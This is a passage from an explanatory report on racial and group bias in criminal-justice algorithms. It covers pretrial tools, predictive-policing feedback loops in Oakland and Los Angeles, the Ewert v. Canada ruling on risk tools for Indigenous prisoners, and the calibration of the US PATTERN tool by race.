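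Replacing the algorithm with judges would not remove the disparity either. In the same data, judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, which is a smaller raw gap than the algorithm's. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the judges' gap to different treatment of people with the same misconduct potential.

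Selective labels made little difference to the measurement. Using only released defendants would have made the estimated gap 1.2 points smaller. But New York released most defendants, and a court that jailed half would have many more outcomes missing. Missing outcomes may also matter more for training a model than for measuring its bias. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used the same judge-based approach to remove racial differences in the model's inputs between people with the same misconduct potential. This eliminated the measured discrimination and made the predictions more accurate, because it also corrected for the missing outcomes.

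Evidence from elsewhere is less direct. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb and colleagues, 2023) treats judges' decisions in Virginia as error-prone guesses about who would miss court or reoffend. It estimates wrongful detention rates of 39.7% for white defendants and 51.4% for Black defendants. These estimates depend heavily on how well a statistical model describes outcomes that nobody observed.

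Researchers are still working out how to test tools on such data. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and co-authors, D'Amour (2025) credits them with giving current heuristics a firmer statistical basis and demonstrating their methods in a criminal justice setting.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Court data don't show what a jailed person would have done if the judge had released them. If a police department sends its officers to one district, most undiscovered crime elsewhere also goes unrecorded. But place-based prediction systems can add new records every day, so an early mistake can affect the next prediction almost immediately.

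PredPol, one of the largest vendors of such systems in the 2010s, adapted its algorithm from models of earthquake aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in a small area at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the area's background rate and the sum runs over its past recorded incidents, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the prediction by an amount that depends on θ, and the effect fades at a speed set by ω. The formula contains nothing about residents, but it also contains nothing about how an incident came to be recorded.

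*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) tested the algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac estimated drug use without police records by combining the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records of drug crime were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These areas, whose residents are mostly non-white and low-income, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

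The researchers then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each area. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across racial groups.

The algorithm produced this result without feedback, by reproducing the skew in the records. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to the data for later days. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Lum and Isaac chose the 20% figure for illustration, so the simulation shows how the feedback loop works but not how strong it is in practice.

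PredPol objected to the choice of drug crimes. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company did not predict them because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Others asked whether the result still held for a product that used crime reports instead of arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data were a version of the department's crime reports. That doesn't fully answer PredPol's objection, because police officers usually initiate reports of drug possession, while victims usually initiate reports of burglary.

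Oakland never used the system. Its police turned down predictive policing, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort Why Oakland Police Turned Down Predictive Policing*. In a 2014 national survey, however, 38% of responding departments already used such technology, and 70% expected to introduce it within two to five years.

### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the feedback loop to a simple mathematical model. One patrol covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day follows the same steps:

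1. Draw a ball at random, put it back, and send the patrol to the matching district.
2. If the patrol discovers a crime there, add another ball of that colour.
3. If it discovers nothing, leave the urn unchanged.

Suppose crime is equally common in both districts and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the patrol makes its first discovery in A, then A has two of the three balls, so it has a two-thirds chance of the next visit. A second discovery in A raises that chance to three-quarters.

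| Discoveries so far | Possible numbers of balls (A:B) | Chance of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2:1, 1:2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3:1, 2:2, 1:3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4:1, 3:2, 2:3, 1:4 | 1/4 |

In the long run, district A's share of patrols settles at a random value between 0% and 100%, with every value equally likely. There is a 40% chance that one district ends up with at least 80% of the patrols, even though both have the same amount of crime.

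With more starting records, the outcome depends more on those records than on chance. If the urn begins with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A's share will probably settle between 50% and 70%. It has no tendency to return to 50%, because the extra patrols in A keep producing extra records there. So when the districts have equal crime, the model usually preserves an early imbalance instead of sending every patrol to one district.

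Ensign and colleagues proved that, in their model of predictive policing, even a slight difference in crime rates eventually sends all patrols to the district with the higher rate. For example, if a visit to district A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to district B 11% of the time, B eventually gets all the patrols. Each discovered crime makes further visits to the same district more likely, so B's small advantage compounds.

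District B can take a very long time to get most of the patrols. If the districts start with equal records, the urn's growth rates imply that B's records must grow about 30 billion-fold before B gets 90% of the patrols. If B had twice as much crime as A, its records would need to grow only 81-fold.

A system that discards old records can end up sending all patrols to one area much sooner than one that keeps them. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with Lum and Isaac's data, giving each record a 1% chance of being discarded each day. They compared the Oakland area that had the most recorded incidents with a randomly chosen one. The first had 609 records and the second had 7, but estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. Allocating patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 61% of the force to the first area, but within 1,000 simulated days the model was sending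 all of it there.

### Correcting for where police look

The correction is to discard a larger share of the discoveries from the district that police visit more. Suppose police send out one patrol a day, to district A 90% of the time and to district B 10% of the time, and a visit to either uncovers a crime 10% of the time. Over 1,000 days, the patrols make about 90 discoveries in A and 10 in B. The department keeps each record from A with a probability of 10%, which is B's share of the patrols, and each record from B with a probability of 90%, which is A's share. About nine records from each district enter the data, so the system can learn that the two are alike.

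A department can make this correction without access to the vendor's code, since it only has to filter the records it feeds in. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol on the Oakland data, the uncorrected predictions varied greatly from run to run. The corrected predictions stayed around the right proportions, though they were still noisy.

The correction accounts for how often police visit a district, but not for what they do there. If officers stop and search more people per visit in district A, they will discover more of its crime, and the filtered data will still overstate A's crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discoveries don't track the true rate.

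Crimes that residents report can enter the data wherever the patrol happens to be, so they weaken the loop. Suppose the crime rate is 20% in A and 30% in B, so that A should get 40% of the patrols, and that residents' reports reflect those rates accurately. The formula in the paper gives these long-run results:

| Weight given to residents' reports | Patrols sent to A |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
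| 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 100% | 40% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents a complete runaway, but A still gets too few patrols unless the system ignores police discoveries altogether.

Crime reports are also biased because, as Lum and Isaac note, reporting depends on how much a community trusts the police, which varies between neighbourhoods. A system built on reports may therefore send too few patrols to places where victims have stopped calling the police. If those places are mostly Black, this is also a racial harm, but the opposite of the one in the Oakland simulation.

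### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham and Mohler, who co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company, argued that the Oakland simulation did not describe how their system worked in practice. With Valasik, they pointed out in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that most place-based systems use data on crimes reported mainly by the public, such as burglary, robbery and assault. If these systems reinforce themselves, they do so by sending police to places where people are asking for help.

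Their evidence came from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. For each day's map, the researchers chose at random between one drawn by the algorithm and one drawn by a police analyst, and the officers didn't know which they had. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

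Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests. Black and Latino people made up about 86% of arrests on the analysts' days and 87% on the algorithm's. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. The algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime, and after adjusting for that, the arrest rate was no higher:

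| Division | Arrests per crime in analysts' boxes | Arrests per crime in algorithm's boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not greatly change who got arrested in the short term. But the analysts may have had the same biases as the algorithm. If both kinds of map sent too many officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, the racial mix of arrests would have been similar on both kinds of day. A comparison with ordinary patrols, without target boxes, would have been more informative about this.

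The design was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The two kinds of map alternated within the same divisions, so any crime that officers recorded on an algorithm day could influence both maps later. Bias that built up over time would have affected both sides of the comparison. The longest of the three experiments lasted only 239 days.

The trial also left out stops and searches that did not end in arrest. The department had about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and only about 24,000 were arrests, so police could have stopped many more Black residents without the study detecting it. Inside the boxes, where any effect should have been strongest, only about 50 of the roughly 500 arrests were of white people, too few to rule out a moderate shift in the racial mix of arrests.

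Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to systems that use reported crimes of this kind, so the Los Angeles trial is compatible with the Oakland simulation. An algorithm trained on drug records can reproduce and amplify past patterns in where police looked for drugs, but training on reported burglaries carries much less risk of repeating police patterns.

### Checking real predictions

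The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had made for police departments in 38 US cities and counties. Neighbourhoods with few predictions tended to be whiter and better off, while those with many tended to have more Black and Latino residents. This shows that the burden of targeting was unequal in practice, which the Oakland simulation could not show. The cause is unclear from this analysis, because either a feedback loop or higher rates of reported crime could produce the same pattern.

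In 2023 The Markup compared 23,631 of the predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from 2018 with the crimes that people later reported to the police. Fewer than 100, or under half a percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The analysis covered only places that police had not patrolled in response to the predictions, so deterrence doesn't explain the misses.

A low hit rate is almost inevitable when each prediction covers a small box and a single shift, and the Los Angeles algorithm still predicted about twice as much crime as the analysts did. But the Plainfield result weakens the common defence of unequal targeting that the neighbourhoods with the most police attention also get the most protection. At Plainfield's hit rate, officers who followed the predictions would have made nearly all of their visits to places where nobody reported the crime they had come to prevent.

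## Why models predict small groups poorly

A model can fail a racial minority even when the records are accurate and complete. Training searches for the formula with the lowest average error across everyone in the data, and that average weights each group's error by its share of the people:

overall error = sum of (group's share × group's error)

Suppose 95% of the people in a dataset belong to the majority and 5% to a minority, and a model gets 20% of the majority and 40% of the minority wrong. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 40% = 21%, only one percentage point above the majority's rate.

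Halving the minority's error to 20% would lower the overall error from 21% to 20%. Cutting the majority's error from 20% to about 19% would do the same without helping the minority. Training can even leave the minority worse off, because a change to the formula that lowered the majority's error by one point and raised the minority's by 15 would still reduce the overall error, to 20.8%.

Because a minority gets little weight in training, the model's error on that group can remain high. The error arises when one formula doesn't suit both groups equally well. If the formula suited both equally, a minority of any size would get predictions as good as everyone else's.

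### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts:

expected error = bias + variance + noise

"Bias" here is a statistical term for the error that remains, however much data the developer has, because the formula cannot fit the group. Suppose that among people with an old conviction, 50% of the majority and 30% of the minority are arrested again, and that such convictions are equally common in both groups. A model with no feature that tracks group membership must give all these people the same prediction. If the training data is 95% majority, that prediction will be 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 30% = 49%, one point too low for the majority and 19 points too high for the minority. Doubling the amount of data with the same mix of people would leave the prediction at 49%.

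A separate estimate for the minority would remove the bias but add variance, the error that depends on which people happen to be in the training data. If the file has n minority members with an old conviction, and their true rate of new arrests is p, the typical error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 30%:

| Minority members with an old conviction | Typical error of the estimate |
| --- | --- |
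| 50 | 6.5 points |
| 200 | 3.2 points |
| 800 | 1.6 points |

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many.

The value of a separate estimate depends on how much the groups differ. The shared prediction has a squared error of 0.19², or 0.036, for the minority, while a separate estimate from n people has an expected squared error of 0.21/n. The separate estimate is more accurate with as few as six people. If the true rates were 33% and 30%, however, the shared prediction would be less than three points off, and a separate estimate would need about 260 people to be more accurate. These calculations ignore the variance of the shared prediction, which is tiny in a large file. In preliminary tests on their own data, Chen and colleagues found that separate models made the predictions worse for both groups, because each model had fewer people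 to learn from.

Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction from the available features. It can be higher for one group if the features are less informative about its members. For example, a pretrial tool might predict whether people will miss court based partly on whether they have a fixed address. Among the majority, this separates people with stable homes from people without them. But if many minority members live with relatives, and the file lists nearly all of them as having no fixed address, the feature does little to help predict which of them will miss court.

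Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors across groups unless the developer adds information or accepts worse predictions than the features allow. Most methods for equalising errors accept worse predictions. Chen and colleagues consider this hard to justify in medicine or criminal justice if better data could narrow the gap instead.

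All three parts measure error against the recorded outcome, and Chen and colleagues do not analyze skewed labels. If arrests in one group depend heavily on where police patrol, some of that group's measured noise reflects policing, and adding a feature for patrols to reduce that noise raises the kitchen-sink problem described earlier.

### What learning curves reveal

Developers can often tell these causes apart by training the model repeatedly on larger and larger samples and plotting each group's error. Chen and colleagues found that the resulting learning curves tend to follow

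error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of people from the group in the training data. The first term shrinks as n grows and mostly reflects variance. The constant δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which comes from bias and noise.

Two invented groups with the same error at the start can have very different curves:

| People from the group in the training data | Error in group A | Error in group B |
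| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 400 | 30% | 37.5% |
| 1,600 | 25% | 36% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 35% |

More data would halve group A's error but would hardly reduce group B's. The developer could try a more flexible model for group B, such as one that lets an old conviction count differently in different groups. If the error falls, the cause was at least partly bias. If it doesn't, noise is the more likely cause, and the developer needs better features.

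The method is least reliable for small groups, which need it most. Chen and colleagues warn that δ, the curve's long-run level, is hard to estimate at realistic sample sizes because the variance term dominates the curve. With only fifty people from a group, a developer would have to guess δ from the steepest part of the curve.

A small group does not necessarily get worse predictions. In one test, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston from the notes that staff wrote in the first 48 hours. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 71%. Patients recorded as "Other", at 15%, had the highest error. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates even though they died at similar rates, about 11% and 10%. Some gaps between groups narrowed with more training data. Among cancer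 patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across the ethnic groups, so developers could look for features that improve predictions for cancer patients.

In another test, a model used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. But according to the fitted curves, a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available features may predict managers' pay less well for women, in which case more detailed job categories could help more than extra records.

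### When people can leave and when they can't

For a commercial product, a high error rate can make a small group even smaller. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services such as speech recognition, where people who get bad results may stop using the product and so stop contributing data. In their model, the size of each group changes from one round of training to the next:

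next round's users = current users × share who stay + new users

Suppose the share of a group's users who leave each round equals the model's error rate for that group. The group's size then settles at the number of new users per round divided by the error rate. With 950 new users per round and a 20% error rate, the majority settles at 4,750 users. With 50 new users per round and a 40% error rate, the minority settles at 125. The minority's share of the data falls from 5% to 2.6%, so it has even less weight when the developer retrains the model.

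Groups that start out equal can become unequal through retraining. In one simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups started at the same size and the model was similarly accurate for both, but chance fluctuations gave one group a slight advantage. Each retraining then favoured the larger group a little more, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from the other group remained in the data. In their tests, a training method that gives extra weight to people for whom the model makes large errors prevented this.

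*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) adds that the right remedy depends on why people leave. Equalising the groups' errors makes sense if errors drive people away. If the developer equalises something else, the gap between the groups' sizes can still grow.

Prisoners can't leave, so this mechanism does not apply to them. Indigenous people made up 28% of Canada's federal prisoners in March 2018 but 4.3% of its population, according to official figures in Giguère, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools*. The number of Indigenous federal prisoners had risen by 43% since 2009, while the total number of federal prisoners had barely changed.

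A prison tool could lose data on a group through selective labels. If it overstates the group's risk, members may be released later, so more of them remain in prison and fewer appear in the training data. A company may notice when customers leave, but a prison service can use a poor tool for decades without any such signal. In Canada, a prisoner challenged such tools in a lawsuit.

### *Ewert v. Canada*

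Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In April 2000 he began filing complaints about the tools that the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, was using to assess him. The dispute ended 18 years later in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). By then it concerned five tools:

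| Tool | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R) | Assessing psychopathy, and also used for the risk of reoffending |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) | Risk of violent reoffending |
| Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG) | Risk of violent reoffending |
| Static-99 | Chance of sexual and violent reoffending |
| Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender (VRS-SO) | Risk of sexual reoffending, used in planning treatment |

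Developers had built and tested these tools mainly with data from non-Indigenous people. The trial judge found that results from some of the tools had influenced decisions about Ewert's security level, his requests for escorted absences and whether to recommend him for parole.

Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools more likely than not worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people because of cultural differences. He called this "cross-cultural variance", which is not the statistical variance described above. Hart could not say whether the effect was small enough to tolerate or serious. Nobody had done the analyses that could rule out a serious effect, and he discounted a 2013 study supporting the PCL-R, partly because its sample was small. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the judge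 gave her evidence little weight.

The prison service had known about these concerns since 2000. It had tested some other tools on Indigenous prisoners and stopped using them for that group, so it knew such research was possible. It told Ewert it would get an independent opinion on the tools he had challenged, but never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint because a review was under way, and at trial ten years later there was no evidence that it had finished the research.

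Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against Ewert because he hadn't shown that the tools were likely to give false results. The Supreme Court disagreed, by seven judges to two, holding that Ewert had to prove only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to check the tools, not that they were inaccurate. This matters for small groups because a prisoner can't practically run a validation study, and without one there may be no proof of error in either direction.

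The court held that if the service wanted to keep using the tools, it must at least research whether and how far they work differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to stop using them for those prisoners or change how it used them. The majority rejected the government's arguments that the duty covered only accurate record-keeping and that an actuarial score could not properly be called accurate or inaccurate. It also pointed out that a tool that underestimates risk endangers the public.

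The court did not find that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk, so it rejected Ewert's claim of unequal treatment under Canada's constitution. It also rejected his claim that using the tools was arbitrary. That claim required proof that their use on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting reoffending, which Hart's evidence did not provide. All nine judges agreed on these points.

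Ewert won a declaration that the service had broken the law. The declaration did not overturn any decision about him or ban the tools, and he would have to start new proceedings for either. The two dissenting judges shared the majority's concern about the service's inaction, but they read the law as requiring only accurate records of test scores and thought Ewert should have challenged the individual decisions instead.

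### Do the tools work for Indigenous prisoners?

Before the Supreme Court ruled, the evidence suggested that most risk factors predicted reoffending less accurately among Indigenous people than among others. *What We Know and Don't Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders*, by Gutierrez, Helmus and Hanson, describes a meta-analysis covering 57,315 Indigenous and 204,977 non-Indigenous people. All eight main risk factors, including criminal history and substance abuse, predicted reoffending in the Indigenous group, but six did so less accurately. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

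Lee, Hanson and Blais responded to the ruling with Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*. It tested Static-99R, a revised version of one of the tools in the case, and the related Static-2002R on men convicted of sexual crimes. Giguère and colleagues studied men in Quebec's provincial system, which handles sentences under two years. They tested the widely used LS/CMI and the ORAC-PCQ, which replaced it in Quebec in 2017.

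| Tool and outcome | AUC, Indigenous men (number) | AUC, comparison group (number) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static-99R, sexual reoffending within 10 years | 0.66 (375) | 0.72 (848) |
| Static-2002R, sexual reoffending within 10 years | 0.61 (101) | 0.72 (416) |
| LS/CMI, new conviction within 2 years | 0.70 (760) | 0.73 (44,077) |
| ORAC-PCQ, new conviction within 1 year | 0.72 (1,168) | 0.77 (19,349) |

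The comparison group is white men in the first two rows and all non-Indigenous men in the others. Every tool ranked Indigenous men less accurately, though most gaps were modest. In the Quebec study, the difference was statistically significant for the ORAC-PCQ but not for the LS/CMI.

A non-significant difference is weak evidence of equal accuracy when one group is small. For the LS/CMI, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 0.74 for Indigenous men and from 0.73 to 0.74 for the non-Indigenous sample. Interval width shrinks with the square root of sample size, so the non-Indigenous interval, from a sample 58 times as large, should be about 7.6 times narrower, which is close to what Giguère and colleagues found. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy and with a gap twice as large as the one observed. The Static-2002R result is even less certain because it rests on 101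 Indigenous men, few of whom reoffended sexually. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of about ±0.15 on the AUC.

The largest recent review, *Risk assessment and recidivism among Indigenous and non-Indigenous persons* (2025), found a smaller gap. It combined 45 studies of 86,409 people from several countries, covering the Hare psychopathy scales, the Level of Service tools and a tool for young people. The median correlation between scores and reoffending was 0.28 for Indigenous people and 0.29 for others. But results varied considerably between studies, and some evidence suggested that the Level of Service tools, which include the LS/CMI, predict less well for Indigenous people. The review makes it hard to argue that these tools fail Indigenous people in general, though a median across different tools, ages and countries can hide a poor result for a particular tool or prison population.

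Ewert complained that the tools overstated his risk, but correlations and AUCs measure how well a tool ranks people. Testing his complaint requires evidence on calibration, which is mixed. Static-99R's predicted rates matched the observed rates for Indigenous men, but Static-2002R's were too high. In an Ontario sample that included 1,692 Indigenous people, an earlier Level of Service tool was well calibrated for those with moderate and high scores, but those with low scores reoffended more often than it predicted. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore suggest that such tools may understate the risk of some Indigenous people, at least as measured by official records.

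### Which cause is at work?

Gutierrez and colleagues review four possible explanations for weaker prediction among Indigenous people, which call for different remedies. One is discrimination in policing and prosecution, which would inflate recorded reoffending and make it harder to tell low-risk people from high-risk ones. More records of the same kind would not fix this problem, because the fault is in the label.

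Another explanation is that a risk factor may mean different things in different groups. Substance abuse might reflect poor self-control in one group and an attempt to cope with trauma in another. In Chen and colleagues' terms, a shared formula would then have high bias for the smaller group. The tools may also omit factors that matter specifically to Indigenous people, such as cultural isolation, which would add noise. Finally, Indigenous people often have many risk factors at once, so someone who looks low-risk on one may be high-risk on others. That would weaken predictions from single factors more than predictions from total scores.

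In the Quebec study, Giguère and colleagues checked whether Indigenous and non-Indigenous men with the same overall level of risk scored differently on individual items. Nine of the ORAC-PCQ's 24 scored items showed a moderate or large difference. The largest was for alcohol abuse. The estimates imply that Indigenous men had about 3.7 times the odds of having this item marked against them as non-Indigenous men at the same overall level of risk. They were less likely to have items such as impulsivity or "adheres to delinquent values" marked.

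These differences do not prove that the items are biased, because alcohol problems may really be more common among Indigenous men at a given level of risk. But the alcohol and drug items on the LS/CMI also predicted new convictions less well for Indigenous men, with an AUC of 0.62 compared with 0.67. Criminal history predicted new convictions almost equally well in both groups, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.71. This pattern is consistent with alcohol problems meaning something different in the two groups. The similar results for criminal history are only partly reassuring, because unequal policing could inflate both past records and new convictions.

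The category "Indigenous" combines many groups. Gutierrez and colleagues note that Canada has about 617 First Nations communities, as well as Métis and Inuit people, and the Quebec data could not be broken down by these groups. A tool might work for First Nations men and fail for Métis men like Ewert without these comparisons showing it.

### The prison service after the ruling

Replacing the tools with staff judgement might not help Indigenous prisoners. Gutierrez and colleagues describe research on the Static Factors Assessment, in which prison staff review a person's record and choose an overall risk rating. Between 1997 and 2012, staff rated 59% of Indigenous prisoners as high risk, compared with 38% of others. Indigenous prisoners had 1.3 times the odds of a high rating compared with other prisoners who had the same totals for criminal history and offence severity. The sum of the criminal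 history items predicted reoffending better than the staff's ratings did. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore favoured keeping validated tools in use while research on the differences continued.

The Correctional Service of Canada has since published studies of another tool, the Custody Rating Scale, which helps determine a new prisoner's security level. *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2024) concluded that the scale still had predictive validity for these men, and *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Women Offenders* reached the same conclusion for women. A scale with predictive validity for a group can still predict less well for that group than for others, or overstate the group's risk.

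The Custody Rating Scale was not one of the five tools in Ewert's case. As of late 2026, public sources don't make clear whether the Correctional Service of Canada itself has completed the research the Supreme Court required on those five. The evidence on Static-99R came from Public Safety Canada, a separate part of the federal government, and the 2025 review drew on studies from several countries.

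The Government of British Columbia's *RREV Issue #16* reports that the province's tool predicts reoffending well for both Indigenous and non-Indigenous people. Giguère and colleagues suggest that Quebec consider different score thresholds or separate norms for Indigenous people. They also want Indigenous people to have a larger role in defining risk, and note that no validated tool developed by Indigenous people exists yet.

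## How overall accuracy hides errors in the US federal prison tool

In Canada, a prisoner had to go to the Supreme Court to establish that the prison service must check whether its risk tools work for Indigenous people. In the United States, the First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to build a risk assessment tool for federal prisons, review it every year and publish the results, including a comparison of demographic groups. The published reviews of this tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), include enough raw counts to show how a tool can have a good overall score while making large errors on some groups.

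### What PATTERN scores and what a low score earns

PATTERN has two scales for men and two for women. For each sex, one scale predicts "general recidivism", meaning any return to federal prison or any new arrest within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than drink-driving. The other predicts a new arrest for a violent offence.

The scales draw on 15 items, and race is not one of them. The general scale for men uses 14:

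| Items | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Age | 0 (over 60) to 35 (under 26) |
| Criminal history | 0 to 40 |
| Past escapes and violence, current violent or sex offence | 0 to 23 |
| Misconduct in prison, refusal to make required payments | 0 to 11 |
| Education, drug treatment, programmes and work training | −22 to 0 |

A total of 5 points or fewer is minimum risk, 6 to 39 is low, 40 to 54 is medium and 55 or more is high. The violent scale has its own cutoffs, and a prisoner's overall level is the higher of the levels from the two scales.

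Prisoners without a disqualifying offence earn 10 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of successful participation in approved programmes. Those at minimum or low risk earn 15 days if their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments. Over a full year of programmes, someone just below the line between low and medium risk can therefore earn about 60 more days than someone just above it. The prisons call the levels below that line "lower" risk and those above it "higher" risk.

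Some prisoners can't reach the low risk level through their own efforts. A 24-year-old in the category for the longest criminal histories starts with 75 points. Even with every possible deduction, he would score 53, which is medium risk. With the same record and deductions, he wouldn't reach the low level until he turned 30.

### One good average, five different results

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, which the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, published in August 2024. The agency's consultants studied 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal 2019, of whom 35,136 were men. They all left before the tool, known as PATTERN, came into use in January 2020, so the consultants later calculated their scores from prison records.

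The tool's AUC ranged from 0.745 to 0.776 across the four scales and follow-up periods of one, two and three years, higher than the 0.64 to 0.73 found for pretrial tools. For men on the general scale, the recidivism rate rose from 10% at minimum risk to 31% at low, 59% at medium and 78% at high.

The results for the same scale look different when separated by race:

| Men, general scale | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
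| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 10,869 | 14,750 | 7,514 | 1,421 | 582 |
| Base rate | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% | 28% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Recidivism compared with white men at the same score (points) | – | −6.6 | −4.3 | +12.5 | −9.3 |
| No recidivism, among those rated lower risk | 74% | 72% | 73% | 47% | 86% |
| Recidivism, among those rated higher risk | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% | 67% |
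| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |

A minus sign in the fourth row means the score overstates the group's risk relative to white men's. PATTERN's points don't come with a stated probability, so the comparison can't show whether the score is right for white men and wrong for the other groups, or the reverse.

Native American men make up 4% of the male sample. At the same score, they had a new arrest or returned to prison 12.5 percentage points more often than white men. More than half of those whom the tool rated lower risk did so. The counts in the review's appendix show what this means for each level:

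| Share with general recidivism | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% | 20% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% | 53% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% | 80% |

A Native American man rated low risk was about as likely to be rearrested or return to prison as a Black man rated medium risk, but only the Native American man could earn the extra credit.

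The false positive rate is 41% for both Black and Native American men, so this measure alone would not have revealed that the score overstates risk in one group and understates it in the other. The rates are equal despite these opposite errors because a false positive rate also depends on how many members of a group have high scores.

The gap between Black and white men is harder to defend in PATTERN than in COMPAS. A higher-risk rating on PATTERN's general scale was right for 66% of Black men and 72% of white men, whereas COMPAS flags were right slightly more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Different base rates make some gap in error rates unavoidable, but they don't require a score to overstate one group's risk.

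The table includes many people whom the credit rules exclude. Only 57% of the men had offences that would have let them earn the extra credit. That share may be lower among Native American men, 70% of whom were in prison for a violent offence. The review does not give results by race for eligible prisoners alone, though an earlier review found that doing so made little difference.

### Why the AUC doesn't change

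A group's AUC depends only on the order of its members' scores, so adding the same number of points to everyone in the group would not change it.

The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* calculated how much each group's scores would have to change for a given score to mean the same risk as it does for white men. In an earlier cohort, people released in fiscal 2014 and 2015, Native American men needed about 15 more points and Asian men about 13.5 fewer. Fifteen points is the full width of today's medium level. If the prisons added 15 points to every Native American man's score, many would move up a level, but the group's AUC would not change.

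This is why Asian men can have both the highest AUC in the table, 0.86, and the second-largest error. PATTERN ranks Asian men by risk against one another very well, but it rates most of them too high.

The AUC for all men includes pairs from different groups, so correcting one group's scores would change it a little. But about 92% of the pairs contain no Native American man. Even if the correction reversed one in ten of the remaining pairs from wrong to right, which would be a large improvement, the overall AUC would rise by less than 0.01.

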